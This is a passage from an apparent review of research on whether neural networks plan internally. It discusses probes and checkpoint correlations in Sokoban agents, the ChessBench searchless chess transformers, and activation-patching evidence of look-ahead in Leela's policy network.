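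To measure the representations, the researchers had each checkpoint play 1,000 levels, trained new one-square probes on its activations, and tested the probes on another 500 levels. As with the final agent, the probes predicted the agent's future steps and box pushes and were scored by macro F1. To measure the benefit from extra time, the researchers ran each checkpoint on 1,000 medium levels, with and without five thinking steps at the start, and counted how many more levels it solved with the extra steps.

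The two measures correlate strongly across checkpoints. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra time only once its plan representations are sufficiently developed, which they take as a sign that it uses them to plan. The pattern holds in all three layers. Probe scores rise mostly early in training, but at 50 million steps they are still somewhat below the final agent's.

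They also tested whether the plan itself improves during the thinking steps. Five thinking steps give the agent 15 ticks, so they compared the probes' scores at the first tick and the 15th. Checkpoints whose scores improved more also tended to solve more additional levels.

This result is closer to the claim about planning, because it concerns a plan that gets better with time. But the probes were trained on activations from the end of a step, after three ticks, so they may do badly at the first tick only because they weren't trained on activations from that tick. Comparing the third tick with the 15th would avoid this problem. Also, if thinking steps change the agent's behaviour for any reason, activations at the first tick may still reflect the moves it would have made without them, while those at the 15th reflect the moves it is about to make. The score would then improve most at the checkpoints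 where thinking steps change behaviour most, whether or not the agent plans.

The count of additional levels can also mislead because, according to the appendix, it includes every level that a checkpoint solves only with thinking steps but doesn't subtract those it solves only without them. If thinking steps merely disturbed the agent, turning 20 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures, the count would be 20 even though the agent solved no more levels than before. A checkpoint too weak to solve any level would score zero, so the count could rise early in training just because the agent becomes good enough to succeed by luck. The net change in levels solved would be a safer measure.

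### Two rising curves

Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if they have nothing to do with each other. The invented example below has five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Probe score | Extra levels solved | Change in score | Change in extra levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 30 | 0.12 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 36 | 0.08 | 6 |
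| 5 | 0.74 | 46 | 0.04 | 10 |

Probe score and extra levels correlate at about 0.97, mostly because both rise over training. Their changes from one checkpoint to the next correlate at only about 0.18. Probe score rises most between two checkpoints where extra levels increase by 10, and it rises much less where extra levels increase most.

Four changes are too few to conclude anything from the correlation of 0.18 either, since it would be compatible with almost any true correlation. Fifty checkpoints provide 49 changes, enough to estimate a weak correlation to within about 0.3, but noise would still be a problem. If an agent gained 50 extra levels over 50 checkpoints, the average change would be one level, and chance could easily move the count by several. Changes over blocks of five or ten million steps would be more informative.

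Bush and colleagues claim that representations have to be good enough before extra time helps. The probe score could therefore rise for a while before the number of extra levels does, so even a weak correlation between changes in the two would not refute their claim.

A simple control would be to correlate the extra levels with something that also rises in training but does not involve planning, such as the probability a chess model gives to legal moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a transformer that starts out giving roughly equal probability to every choice. It first learns to move its own pieces and eventually puts high probability on all the legal moves, with most of the change near the start of training. This increase would probably correlate well with any planning measure that rises early, even though a network can recognize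 legal moves without planning.

In Sokoban, the most worrying alternative is general skill, because it could affect both measures. A better player's moves may be easier to predict, and a better player can finish more of the levels in which extra time prevents an early mistake. The standard way to adjust for skill is a partial correlation. If x is the probe score, y the number of extra levels and z the share of levels solved without thinking steps, it is

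r(x,y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If x and y correlate at 0.97, as in the example, and each correlates with skill at 0.98, their partial correlation is about 0.24. If each correlated with skill at 0.97 instead, it would be about 0.49. Measurement error could easily account for a 0.01 difference in the correlations with skill, so a statistical adjustment within one training run is unlikely to settle the matter.

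### Labels that depend on the agent

The probes' labels are a further difficulty. The right answer for a square is what the agent will actually do there later, so it depends on the agent as well as on the board. Bush and colleagues write a label as a function of four things:

label = C(board, square, history, θ)

where the history is the boards the agent has already seen in the level and θ is its current parameters. They defend this choice on the grounds that a planning agent has good reason to represent its own future behaviour. That is reasonable for studying one trained agent. Between checkpoints, however, a change in θ alters both the activations and the right answers. The score can rise because the network represents the future better or because its future has become easier to predict.

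Bush and colleagues retrained the probes at every checkpoint to avoid testing them on outdated labels, but retraining does not make the prediction task equally hard at each checkpoint.

The task may be very different early in training. The final agent produced 106,600 steps of probe training data from 3,000 levels, or about 36 per level. Each failed level lasts 115 to 120 steps, so an early checkpoint that solves no levels produces about three times as many steps per level, many of them from positions in which it is already stuck.

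If a stuck agent stops pushing boxes, the correct answer for nearly every square is "never". A probe that always gives this answer has an F1 score close to 1 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is about 0.2. A low score at an early checkpoint may therefore mainly reflect how rarely the agent pushes boxes, which leaves the probe with few examples to learn from. A high score could also be misleading, since an agent that repeats the same few pushes is easy to predict.

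McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They probed AlphaZero's neural network throughout a million training steps for human chess concepts, such as material balance, king safety and piece mobility. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using this network together with a search program. The concept labels depend only on the position, so whether a player has both bishops, for example, is the same for every checkpoint. The positions were also the same, because they came from a fixed collection of human games instead of AlphaZero's own. Any change in a probe's score therefore had to come from the network.

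Researchers could do something similar in Sokoban by showing every checkpoint the boards from the final agent's games and probing for the final agent's moves. Optimal solutions would also work as fixed labels. Neither would show whether an early checkpoint represents its own bad plans, so fixed labels should supplement the original ones. Comparing the two sets of scores could separate the two reasons for a rising score. If early activations predicted the final agent's moves about as well as late activations did, most of the original rise would have come from the agent's behaviour becoming easier to predict.

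In the AlphaZero study, many concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, just when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run developed in a very similar way, so the timing was not an accident of one run. But because so many concepts appeared together, we cannot tell from the timing which of them the network uses to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues also say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

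### The rise and decline of the planning effect

Bush and colleagues' checkpoints end at 50 million training steps. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the planning effect of their DRC(3,3) over 2 billion training steps, measured as the share of levels solved with eight thinking steps minus the share solved with none. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it stayed roughly constant on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

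The agent kept improving during this period, so a late checkpoint can look less like a planner than an earlier, weaker one when judged by the planning effect on medium levels. An agent that planned perfectly and solved every level immediately would have a planning effect of zero.

This also affects how to read the correlation over the first 50 million steps. Bush and colleagues trained their agent differently, so its timing may differ. But if its planning effect also declined later in training while its probe scores kept improving slightly, the strong correlation would weaken over a longer period.

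Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent learns better rules for when to think on medium levels. The agent's pacing makes this plausible, since an agent that already waits before risky pushes needs forced thinking steps less. If they are right, later checkpoints should pace more on the medium levels where extra time helped earlier checkpoints, or at least push their first box later. But the published pacing results come mainly from fully trained agents.

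A simpler explanation is that fewer levels remain for thinking steps to solve. The final agent failed 23.4% of medium levels without thinking steps, and six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points, so they solved about a fifth of the levels it would otherwise have failed. The table shows how large the gain would have been if thinking steps had solved the same fraction of failed levels throughout training.

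| Training steps | Medium levels failed | Gain if thinking steps solve a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 52.1% | 10.4 points |
| 500 million | 33.4% | 6.7 points |
| 1 billion | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| 2 billion | 23.4% | 4.7 points |

This explanation predicts a slow decline after 200 million steps, even if the way the agent uses time doesn't change. The decline could be even faster, because the remaining levels are probably harder than those the agent has learned to solve, and it may be unable to solve some of them however long it thinks. It would also make sense for the effect to persist on the hard levels, which Guez and colleagues selected because a trained DRC(3,3) kept failing them, since the agent is less likely to run out of unsolved levels there.

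The explanation does not cover the growth in the planning effect up to about 200 million steps. The agent was presumably failing fewer and fewer levels during that period, so extra time must have let it solve a growing fraction of the levels it would otherwise have failed. This suggests that the agent was getting better at using it.

The agent might also have learned to build its plans in fewer ticks. It would then finish more of them before its first move and have less use for extra time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could take the medium levels that an early checkpoint solved only with thinking steps and give them to later checkpoints. If a later checkpoint solves them without pacing, it has become faster or better at planning, or has learned heuristics that make the planning unnecessary. If it paces first, it has learned when to wait. They could also report the gain as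 a fraction of failed levels,

(share solved with thinking steps − share solved without) / (1 − share solved without)

which would at least remove the effect of having fewer failures to correct.

### Competition between paths in the weights

Researchers can also look for the planning mechanism in each checkpoint's weights, which requires no probes or labels. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for the competition between paths, in which a strong path for a box suppresses conflicting ones.

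They looked at the channels that hold the near-future moves of boxes and computed two averages at each checkpoint. The average s covers the weights from each direction's channels to themselves, and c covers the weights between channels for different directions. For paths to compete, s should be positive, so that a path reinforces itself, and c should be negative, so that it suppresses others. They combined the two as

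W = (s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

which ranges from −1 to 1. For the first 10 million steps, both averages were close to zero and W was about −1. Over the next 9 million, s became positive and c became negative. W reached 1 at 19 million steps, before the agent had completed 1% of its training, and stayed there.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a rapid phase transition, but the formula exaggerates how sudden it was. W equals 1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small they are. It is 1 when s = 0.001 and c = −0.001 (0.002/0.002), and also 1 at the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2 (0.7/0.7). So at 19 million steps the weights had the right signs, but the competition may still have been too weak to matter, and the weights kept growing long afterward. The initial value of −1 is equally uninformative, since weights near zero have hardly any effect whatever their signs.

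The timing is still informative because the earlier study tracked the planning effect in this same network. The weights had the right signs by 19 million steps, most of the planning effect had appeared by 70 million, and it peaked at around 200 million. A mechanism that helps the agent use extra time should appear before most of the benefit does, and this one did. But many other things developed between 19 and 70 million steps, so this order is only modest evidence.

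Taufeeque and colleagues found paths and similar mechanisms for extending them in four other trained DRC(3,3) networks, and competition between paths in most of the networks. They tracked the timing in only one network. They also chose which channels to follow based on the channels' role in the final network, so they could have missed plans that an early checkpoint stored in other channels.

The comparison needs a checkpoint that plays well without planning, and the early date makes one difficult to find. The DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues already solved most unfiltered levels after 20 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that their learning curve is compatible with that one. The agent therefore seems to become competent at about the time when competition between paths begins to form. This architecture may never produce a suitable checkpoint, because one from well before then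 may not plan but probably plays badly, and a later one that plays well may already plan.

### An untrained network as the zero point

Nobody expects a network with random weights to plan, so probing one could show how much a probe can achieve without planning. Bush and colleagues' first checkpoint had already trained for a million steps. Their main baseline, a probe on the raw board, is probably too weak for this purpose.

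A probe on one square of the raw board receives only the seven numbers that describe what is on that square, while a probe on the agent's activations receives 32 numbers that depend on many other squares too. Even with random weights, the encoder and nine ConvLSTM layers can together carry information ten squares, which is more than the width of the board. McGrath and colleagues similarly note that even an untrained AlphaZero network turns the 7,616 numbers that describe a position into 16,384 activations, which gives a probe more inputs.

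An untrained Sokoban agent could therefore score well above the raw-board probe, whose macro F1 for future box pushes is about 0.25. The untrained agent's actual score is unknown, so it is unclear how much of an early checkpoint's score reflects training.

The untrained agent's own future moves would be useless as labels, because it may spend the whole level walking into a wall. Researchers would have to feed it the boards from the trained agent's games in their original order, so that its memory fills up normally, and probe for the trained agent's moves. The difference between the two agents' probe scores would then come only from what the network learned, though some of it could reflect better features for describing the board instead of a plan.

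### Separating planning from skill

Several training runs would help more than additional checkpoints from one. Bush and colleagues' fifty checkpoints all come from one agent, so if two abilities happened to develop together in that run, the coincidence would appear in all fifty. Runs with different random starting weights would also allow comparisons between checkpoints of equal skill. If two checkpoints from different runs solved the same share of medium levels without thinking steps, but the second had much clearer plan representations, the second should gain more from extra thinking steps. If it did not, general skill would be the better explanation of the original correlation. Taufeeque and colleagues have already trained five DRC(3,3) agents. Matching a late feedforward agent to an early DRC also controls for skill, but brings back the differences between architectures.

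Interventions could test the connection more directly. Bush and colleagues intervened on their trained agent, including on corridor levels that it fails without time to think. When they edited its activations to represent a future step into the corridor, it could solve such levels without any thinking steps. The edit apparently supplied the part of the plan that the agent would otherwise need time to work out.

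Researchers could repeat this edit at every checkpoint. If thinking steps help because they complete the plan, the edit should start to work at about the same point in training as the thinking steps do. If the edit worked much earlier, the agent could use a plan before it could build one in the extra time. If it worked only later, the early gains from thinking steps would need another explanation. An early checkpoint might respond correctly to the edit and still fail to finish the level, so the test should record both whether the agent's next push changes and whether it solves the level.

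## Chess transformers trained on engine evaluations

Early checkpoints are usually weak players, so differences between them and later ones may reflect skill rather than planning. Comparison networks as strong as the supposed planner would avoid this problem, and chess seems to offer some. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that play very well without a search program. "Without search" refers only to the absence of that program, so the networks might still plan internally.

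### Three training targets

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site where most players are human and vary widely in strength. After removing duplicates, they had about 530 million positions. They ran the chess engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move. These searches produced 15.3 billion move evaluations, about 29 per position, and would have taken a single machine roughly 8,680 days. The team released the data as ChessBench.

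Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted the scores to win percentages:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

The formula for converting an engine's evaluation into a chance of winning gives 59% for a one-pawn advantage and 75% for a three-pawn advantage. The main networks were trained to predict which of 128 equal bins, spanning 0% to 100%, contained that chance.

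They compared three training targets, each with its own way of choosing a move.

- **Position values:** the network receives a position s and predicts its win percentage, V(s). A program tries every legal move, runs the network on each resulting position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- **Move values:** the network receives a position and one legal move a, and predicts the win percentage after that move, Q(s, a). The program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.
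- **Best moves:** the network receives a position and gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. It learns to favour the move that Stockfish rated highest, and the program plays the most probable legal move after a single run.

The three main networks predict move values. The smallest has 9 million parameters in 8 layers, the middle one has 136 million in 8 layers that are four times as wide, and the largest has 270 million in 16 layers of that greater width. All three take the position as input in a string of 77 characters, 64 of which represent the squares of the board. They have no memory and receive almost no information about earlier moves.

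### Playing strength

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. The table shows the programs' ratings from a tournament between them and the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles each one solved.

| Player | Search program during play | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9M transformer | no | 2007 | 85.5% |
| 136M transformer | no | 2224 | 92.1% |
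| 270M transformer | no | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1853 | 82.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | yes | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | yes | 2706 | 99.1% |

AlphaZero's policy network suggests moves and its value network evaluates positions. Even the 9-million-parameter transformer was stronger than either network alone, although AlphaZero's networks have 27.6 million parameters. But the largest transformer was about 200 points weaker than AlphaZero with search and about 400 points weaker than Stockfish, which supplied the training labels.

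The word "grandmaster" in the title comes from the 270M network's rating of 2895 in 174 fast games against humans on Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because humans resign lost positions sooner, the two pools of players have poorly aligned ratings, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for all such networks because nobody has tested them at slow time controls.

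### Puzzles and their difficulty

The puzzles have difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867, and a network has to find every move of the solution to get credit. Only 1.33% of the starting positions appear in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the results. Ruoss and colleagues found that Stockfish solved the most puzzles at every level of difficulty. The 270M transformer came second, ahead of AlphaZero's value network and the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

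A high average score on chess puzzles can hide a much lower score on hard ones. Miłosz and colleagues found that a newer network from the Leela project solved 93.9% of 100,000 random Lichess puzzles, but 60.0% of puzzles rated 2400 or higher.

They also tested it on forced checkmates of different lengths, mostly from a collection assembled for *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Longer solutions offer more chances for error, which would lower the score even if each move were equally easy. Dividing the score for mates in five by the score for mates in four roughly removes this effect. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after a correct first move, so the ratio estimates how often the network found that move.

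| Mate in | Whole solution correct | Estimated accuracy on first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The estimate assumes that the positions reached during long mates are as hard as ordinary positions with shorter mates. If so, the first move itself is harder to find when the mate is further away. A network that can look only a few moves ahead would have this difficulty, but so would one that recognizes mating patterns, if the patterns for long mates are rarer or more complicated.

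### Size, depth and labels

The same two explanations apply to the rise in puzzle accuracy with network size. A larger network can store more patterns, and it can also do more internal computation, possibly including look-ahead.

Among the three networks, going from 9 to 136 million parameters widened the layers without adding any, and cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 14.5% to 7.9%. Doubling both the layers and the parameters then cut the share only to 6.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came without more layers, which is weak evidence against the idea that larger networks solve more puzzles mainly because they have more layers to look further ahead with. It does not rule out look-ahead, because a wider network could follow more lines of play at once.

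Ruoss and colleagues also varied depth while holding the number of parameters constant, because transformers may learn to run an iterative computation, such as search, across their layers.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 62.3% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 62.3% |

Performance improved with depth up to about eight layers. The 16-layer network's layers had to be narrower, which may have cancelled any benefit from the added depth.

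Accuracy rose by 19 points on puzzles but only 8 on ordinary positions when the number of layers increased from two to eight. This difference would be expected if the models looked ahead internally, since puzzles usually require more calculation. But part of it arises because puzzle solutions contain several moves, all of which must be correct. If every solution had two moves, the rise from 62.3% to 81.3% would correspond to a rise from about 79% to 90% per move. Agreement with Stockfish on ordinary positions also has a lower ceiling, since Stockfish often chooses between moves of nearly equal value.

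The training target had a large effect on playing strength. Among small networks trained on the same games, the move-value network was 235 Elo points stronger than the position-value network and 492 points stronger than the best-move network. But a game yields far more move values than positions, and when each network had 40 million training examples, the two value networks were about equal. Both were still about 250 points stronger than the best-move network.

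Ruoss and colleagues think the best-move network lagged because its labels omit how good the other moves were. Another likely reason is that the value networks run once per legal move and the program compares the results. AlphaZero's value network benefits from the same procedure and is 233 points stronger than its policy network.

Raising Stockfish's time limit for labeling the training data from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds did not improve the small network's puzzle accuracy, which stayed between 83% and 85%. Networks of this size apparently cannot benefit from the more accurate labels.

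### Known weaknesses

The game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect repetitions. The researchers added a rule that gives a move a value of 50% if it would cause such a draw.

The network also has trouble finishing games it has almost won. In one position it could force mate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Both moves fell into the highest bin, and on its next turn the network might switch to another winning line. This is only weak evidence against planning, because training never rewarded the network for predicting how long a win would take, so it could look ahead perfectly and still rate the two mates equally.

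To deal with this on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever both the network and Stockfish gave all five win percentages above 99%. The Lichess ratings therefore partly reflect moves chosen by a search engine, though only in positions that were already won.

The network's tactical mistakes are more informative, because they show a limit on its look-ahead without showing that it has none. Strong human players who studied its games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move. A player that reliably looked even two moves ahead would not make this mistake, but one with unreliable look-ahead might.

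### Three meanings of "searchless"

"Searchless" can mean that no search program runs while a network plays, that no search went into its training labels, or that nothing like search happens inside it. The ChessBench networks are searchless by construction only in the first sense, and even that needs some qualification.

The best-move policy clearly meets this condition, since the network runs once and the program plays its top choice. Ruoss and colleagues accept that the position-value policy may count as one-step search and limit their claim to the other two. But the move-value policy is also close to one-step search, because it scores every legal move by its predicted outcome and plays the best one. The main difference is that the move-value network has to infer how a move changes the position, while the position-value program makes the move and gives the network the resulting position.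 *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes policies of this kind, including those of the main ChessBench networks, as emulating a search of depth one. None of the three policies compares longer sequences of moves.

The training labels come from search, because Stockfish searched before it scored each move. To predict those scores well, a network might learn patterns that correlate with the results of search, or it might learn to do some of the search itself, and training favors whichever is more accurate.

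Other chess networks learn without engine labels. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter transformer to predict human moves in 1.07 billion Lichess games. It reached an Elo of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish, which is not comparable with the ratings above. Human players also look ahead, so the moves they make still partly reflect planning.

It is unknown whether the ChessBench networks search internally. Ruoss and colleagues describe their trained networks as a good approximation of Stockfish, and as evidence that transformers can approximate complex algorithms. This is a claim about outputs, and a network can give nearly the same answers as an algorithm without following its steps. They also say that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and has to solve puzzles through good value estimates. That is true of the program, but estimating the value of a sharp position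 may itself require the network to work out the next few moves.

The team later published the work at the NeurIPS conference as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. An ordinary planner does its computation at every move, whereas an amortized one does most of it in advance, here through Stockfish's labels and the training of the network. The new title describes more accurately where the search took place, but it doesn't show what the network does when it plays. Jenner and colleagues were careful to say only that the network plays without "external" search.

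No one appears to have published a test for look-ahead inside the ChessBench networks. Jenner et al. and Cruz found evidence of look-ahead in a Leela network, and later studies of how strong chess transformers work internally have also used Leela.

Such a test should be feasible, since the trained networks are public and each square of the board has its own token. A move-value network already receives the candidate move as input, so decoding that move would not be evidence of planning. Researchers could instead probe for the opponent's best reply and the player's move after that. They could then edit those representations and check whether the predicted value changes accordingly. For example, the value should fall if the edit replaces a harmless reply with one that refutes the candidate move.

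### Unfamiliar positions and variants

A chess engine that searches can apply the same procedure to any legal position, so unusual positions should hurt it less than they hurt a network that relies on familiar patterns. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, researchers trained a 270M-parameter best-move network on ChessBench after removing all positions in which a player had either more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on those positions and some stranger ones.

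| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network nearly always made legal moves, but it chose much worse ones outside the puzzles. Agreement with Stockfish exaggerates the decline in the shuffled starting positions, because many moves there are about equally good. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time in those positions, but only 14% of the time in the positions full of knights.

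Whole games are a better measure. The researchers had the network play weakened versions of Stockfish in ordinary chess and in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. In ordinary chess, the network was 214 Elo points stronger than Stockfish at skill level 1. In Chess960, it was 24 points weaker, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network finished below the weakest engine.

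On Lichess, by contrast, where the network played both humans and programs, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so the variant handicaps both sides. That would fit an earlier result from Ruoss and colleagues, whose 9M network's rating against programs on Lichess fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960.

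These results show that the networks depend on familiar positions more than engines do, but not that they lack look-ahead. A network that looked ahead would still rely on learned judgments of which moves to consider and how good the resulting positions are, and both could fail on a strange board. In Horde, Black also wins differently, by capturing every white pawn, and a network trained to checkmate a king has no information about this goal, however well it calculates.

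The network in these tests was also much weaker than the main ChessBench networks. It solved 58.8% of familiar puzzles, while the 270M move-value network solved 93.5% of a similar set. Training only on best moves may have caused some of its failures, and the stronger network might do better.

### Architecture and computation

Monroe and Chalmers showed that playing strength depends heavily on architecture. They built transformers for Leela with one token per square and a method that lets the network learn how each pair of squares is related, since distant squares on the same diagonal, for example, may be relevant to each other. The table compares their networks, called CF, with the ChessBench ones. A "policy" agent runs its network once and plays the top move. A "value" agent evaluates every legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers counted as 20 runs.

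| Agent | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-6M, policy | 2105 | 65.3% | 0.2 billion |
| ChessBench 9M, value | 2007 | 85.5% | 14.2 billion |
| CF-240M, policy | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| CF-240M, value | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| ChessBench 270M, value | 2299 | 93.5% | 427 billion |

Monroe and Chalmers report that CF-240M matches the largest ChessBench network with 30 times less computation. Most of that reduction comes from running the network once instead of 20 times. When both agents evaluate every legal move, CF-240M uses 1.7 times less computation and is 86 points stronger.

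Differences in training could also explain this lead, because the CF networks learned from Leela's games against itself. Monroe and Chalmers isolated the effect of architecture better in a smaller experiment, where they trained three versions of the 6M network that differed only in how they represented the relations between squares. The best version predicted the training games' top moves 59.3% of the time and the simplest 57.4%. This 1.8-point gain is slightly more than they would expect from doubling the network's size.

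*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares a newer Leela transformer with an older convolutional network that has nearly the same number of parameters. When each network played its top move after a single run, the transformer had an Elo rating of 2374 and the convolutional network 2096, though the transformer used less computation. The comparison does not show that either network plans more than the other.

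Puzzle accuracy is not a reliable guide to playing strength either. CF-6M is about 100 Elo points stronger than the 9M ChessBench network, but its puzzle accuracy is 20 percentage points lower. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer Leela network further on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) found that a strong board-game transformer won more often with search, whether a separate program ran the search or the model wrote it out as text. A single pass through the network therefore doesn't do everything that search can, though it may do some of it.

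### The ChessBench networks as comparison networks

Researchers already use networks of this type as baselines. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares a model designed to search implicitly with transformers trained on each of the three targets, and adds tree search to two of them. In most of the experiments, these baselines learned from 10,000 games, a thousandth of the ChessBench data, so they probably play much worse than the original networks. The comparison measures the new model's gain over ordinary training, but not its gain over a network known to contain no search.

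The original 270M ChessBench network would be a better match for Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) rated the Leela policy network that Jenner and colleagues had studied at 2268, on a scale tied to the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues. The 270M network was rated 2299 in that tournament, which gives it an expected score of 54% against Leela. The two networks also have similar serial depth in a single run, with 15 layers in Leela and 16 in the 270M network. A large difference in their internal signs of look-ahead would therefore be hard to attribute to skill or depth.

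Differences in training would remain a serious confound. The ChessBench network was trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games, while Leela was trained on its own games to predict which moves its search had examined most. Both sets of labels come from search, but they may lead to different internal computations. Leela's labels give weight to several promising moves, which might encourage a network to represent alternatives. The two networks' layers also differ in width.

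The two networks also do different jobs. Leela's policy network has to find a good move in a single run, whereas the ChessBench network evaluates one proposed move at a time and the program compares the results. To reach equal strength, the ChessBench network needs 20 or more runs for each move played. It may need less look-ahead within each run, because the program has already supplied the first move. A best-move network would match Leela's task more closely, but the existing ones are weaker players.

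## Look-ahead in Leela's policy network and its weaker comparison networks

Researchers have looked for look-ahead most thoroughly in the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is feedforward, with 15 transformer layers and about 109 million parameters. The full engine uses it to guide a tree search, but the network can also choose a move alone, in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned their copy to ignore earlier positions in the game. Someone judging by architecture alone would class the network as a non-planner, along with the feedforward Sokoban agents whose plans researchers later decoded.

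The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 entries (64 × 64), and each entry sets how much one square receives from another. To score a move, the network uses only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves in the activations of the squares they involve.

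Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the third move is the second by the player who moved first. In the example at the start, the first move is the knight sacrifice, whose target square is g6, and the third is the rook's checkmate, whose target square is h4.

### Choosing puzzles with a weaker network

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to solve with heuristics. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a convolutional chess network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela. They kept the puzzles that met three conditions.

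- Little Demon 2 gave none of the player's moves in the solution more than 10% probability.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is nearly forced.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. The rule removes the puzzles that the weaker network solves, as well as those in which it prefers a wrong move but gives the right one a fair chance.

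The exact thresholds are uncertain. Cruz used 5% and 70% for Little Demon 2, as did Sandmann and colleagues, and both attributed these values to the original study, so the original paper's text may not match its code. The choice probably matters little, because Sandmann and colleagues obtained a similar number of puzzles (23,601).

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be especially hard for the weaker network.

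### Patching the squares of future moves

Activation patching shows which squares hold information that the network needs. It works as follows.

1. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a corrupted copy of it, in which they have added or removed a pawn or moved another piece.
2. They run the puzzle again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy.
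3. They measure how far this lowers the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.

In early layers, patching matters most at the square that differs between the two boards. In middle layers, the third move's target square becomes important, and in late layers the first move's target square dominates. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

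For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. It averaged only 0.55 across puzzles. This is a demanding control because it uses whichever of those squares matters most in each puzzle.

Jenner and colleagues also used Little Demon 2 to select the corrupted boards. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. From these, they chose the change that altered the weaker network's move probabilities least. This excludes obvious changes, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the first move's target square. But the remaining changes are those that affect Leela and not Little Demon 2, and Leela might respond to them because it has learned more tactical patterns.

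### Attention heads that connect moves

When Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, head L12H12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its strongest entry carries information from the third-move target to the first-move target. In the example, that would be from h4, where the rook gives checkmate, to g6, where the knight would be sacrificed.

Setting this single entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect.

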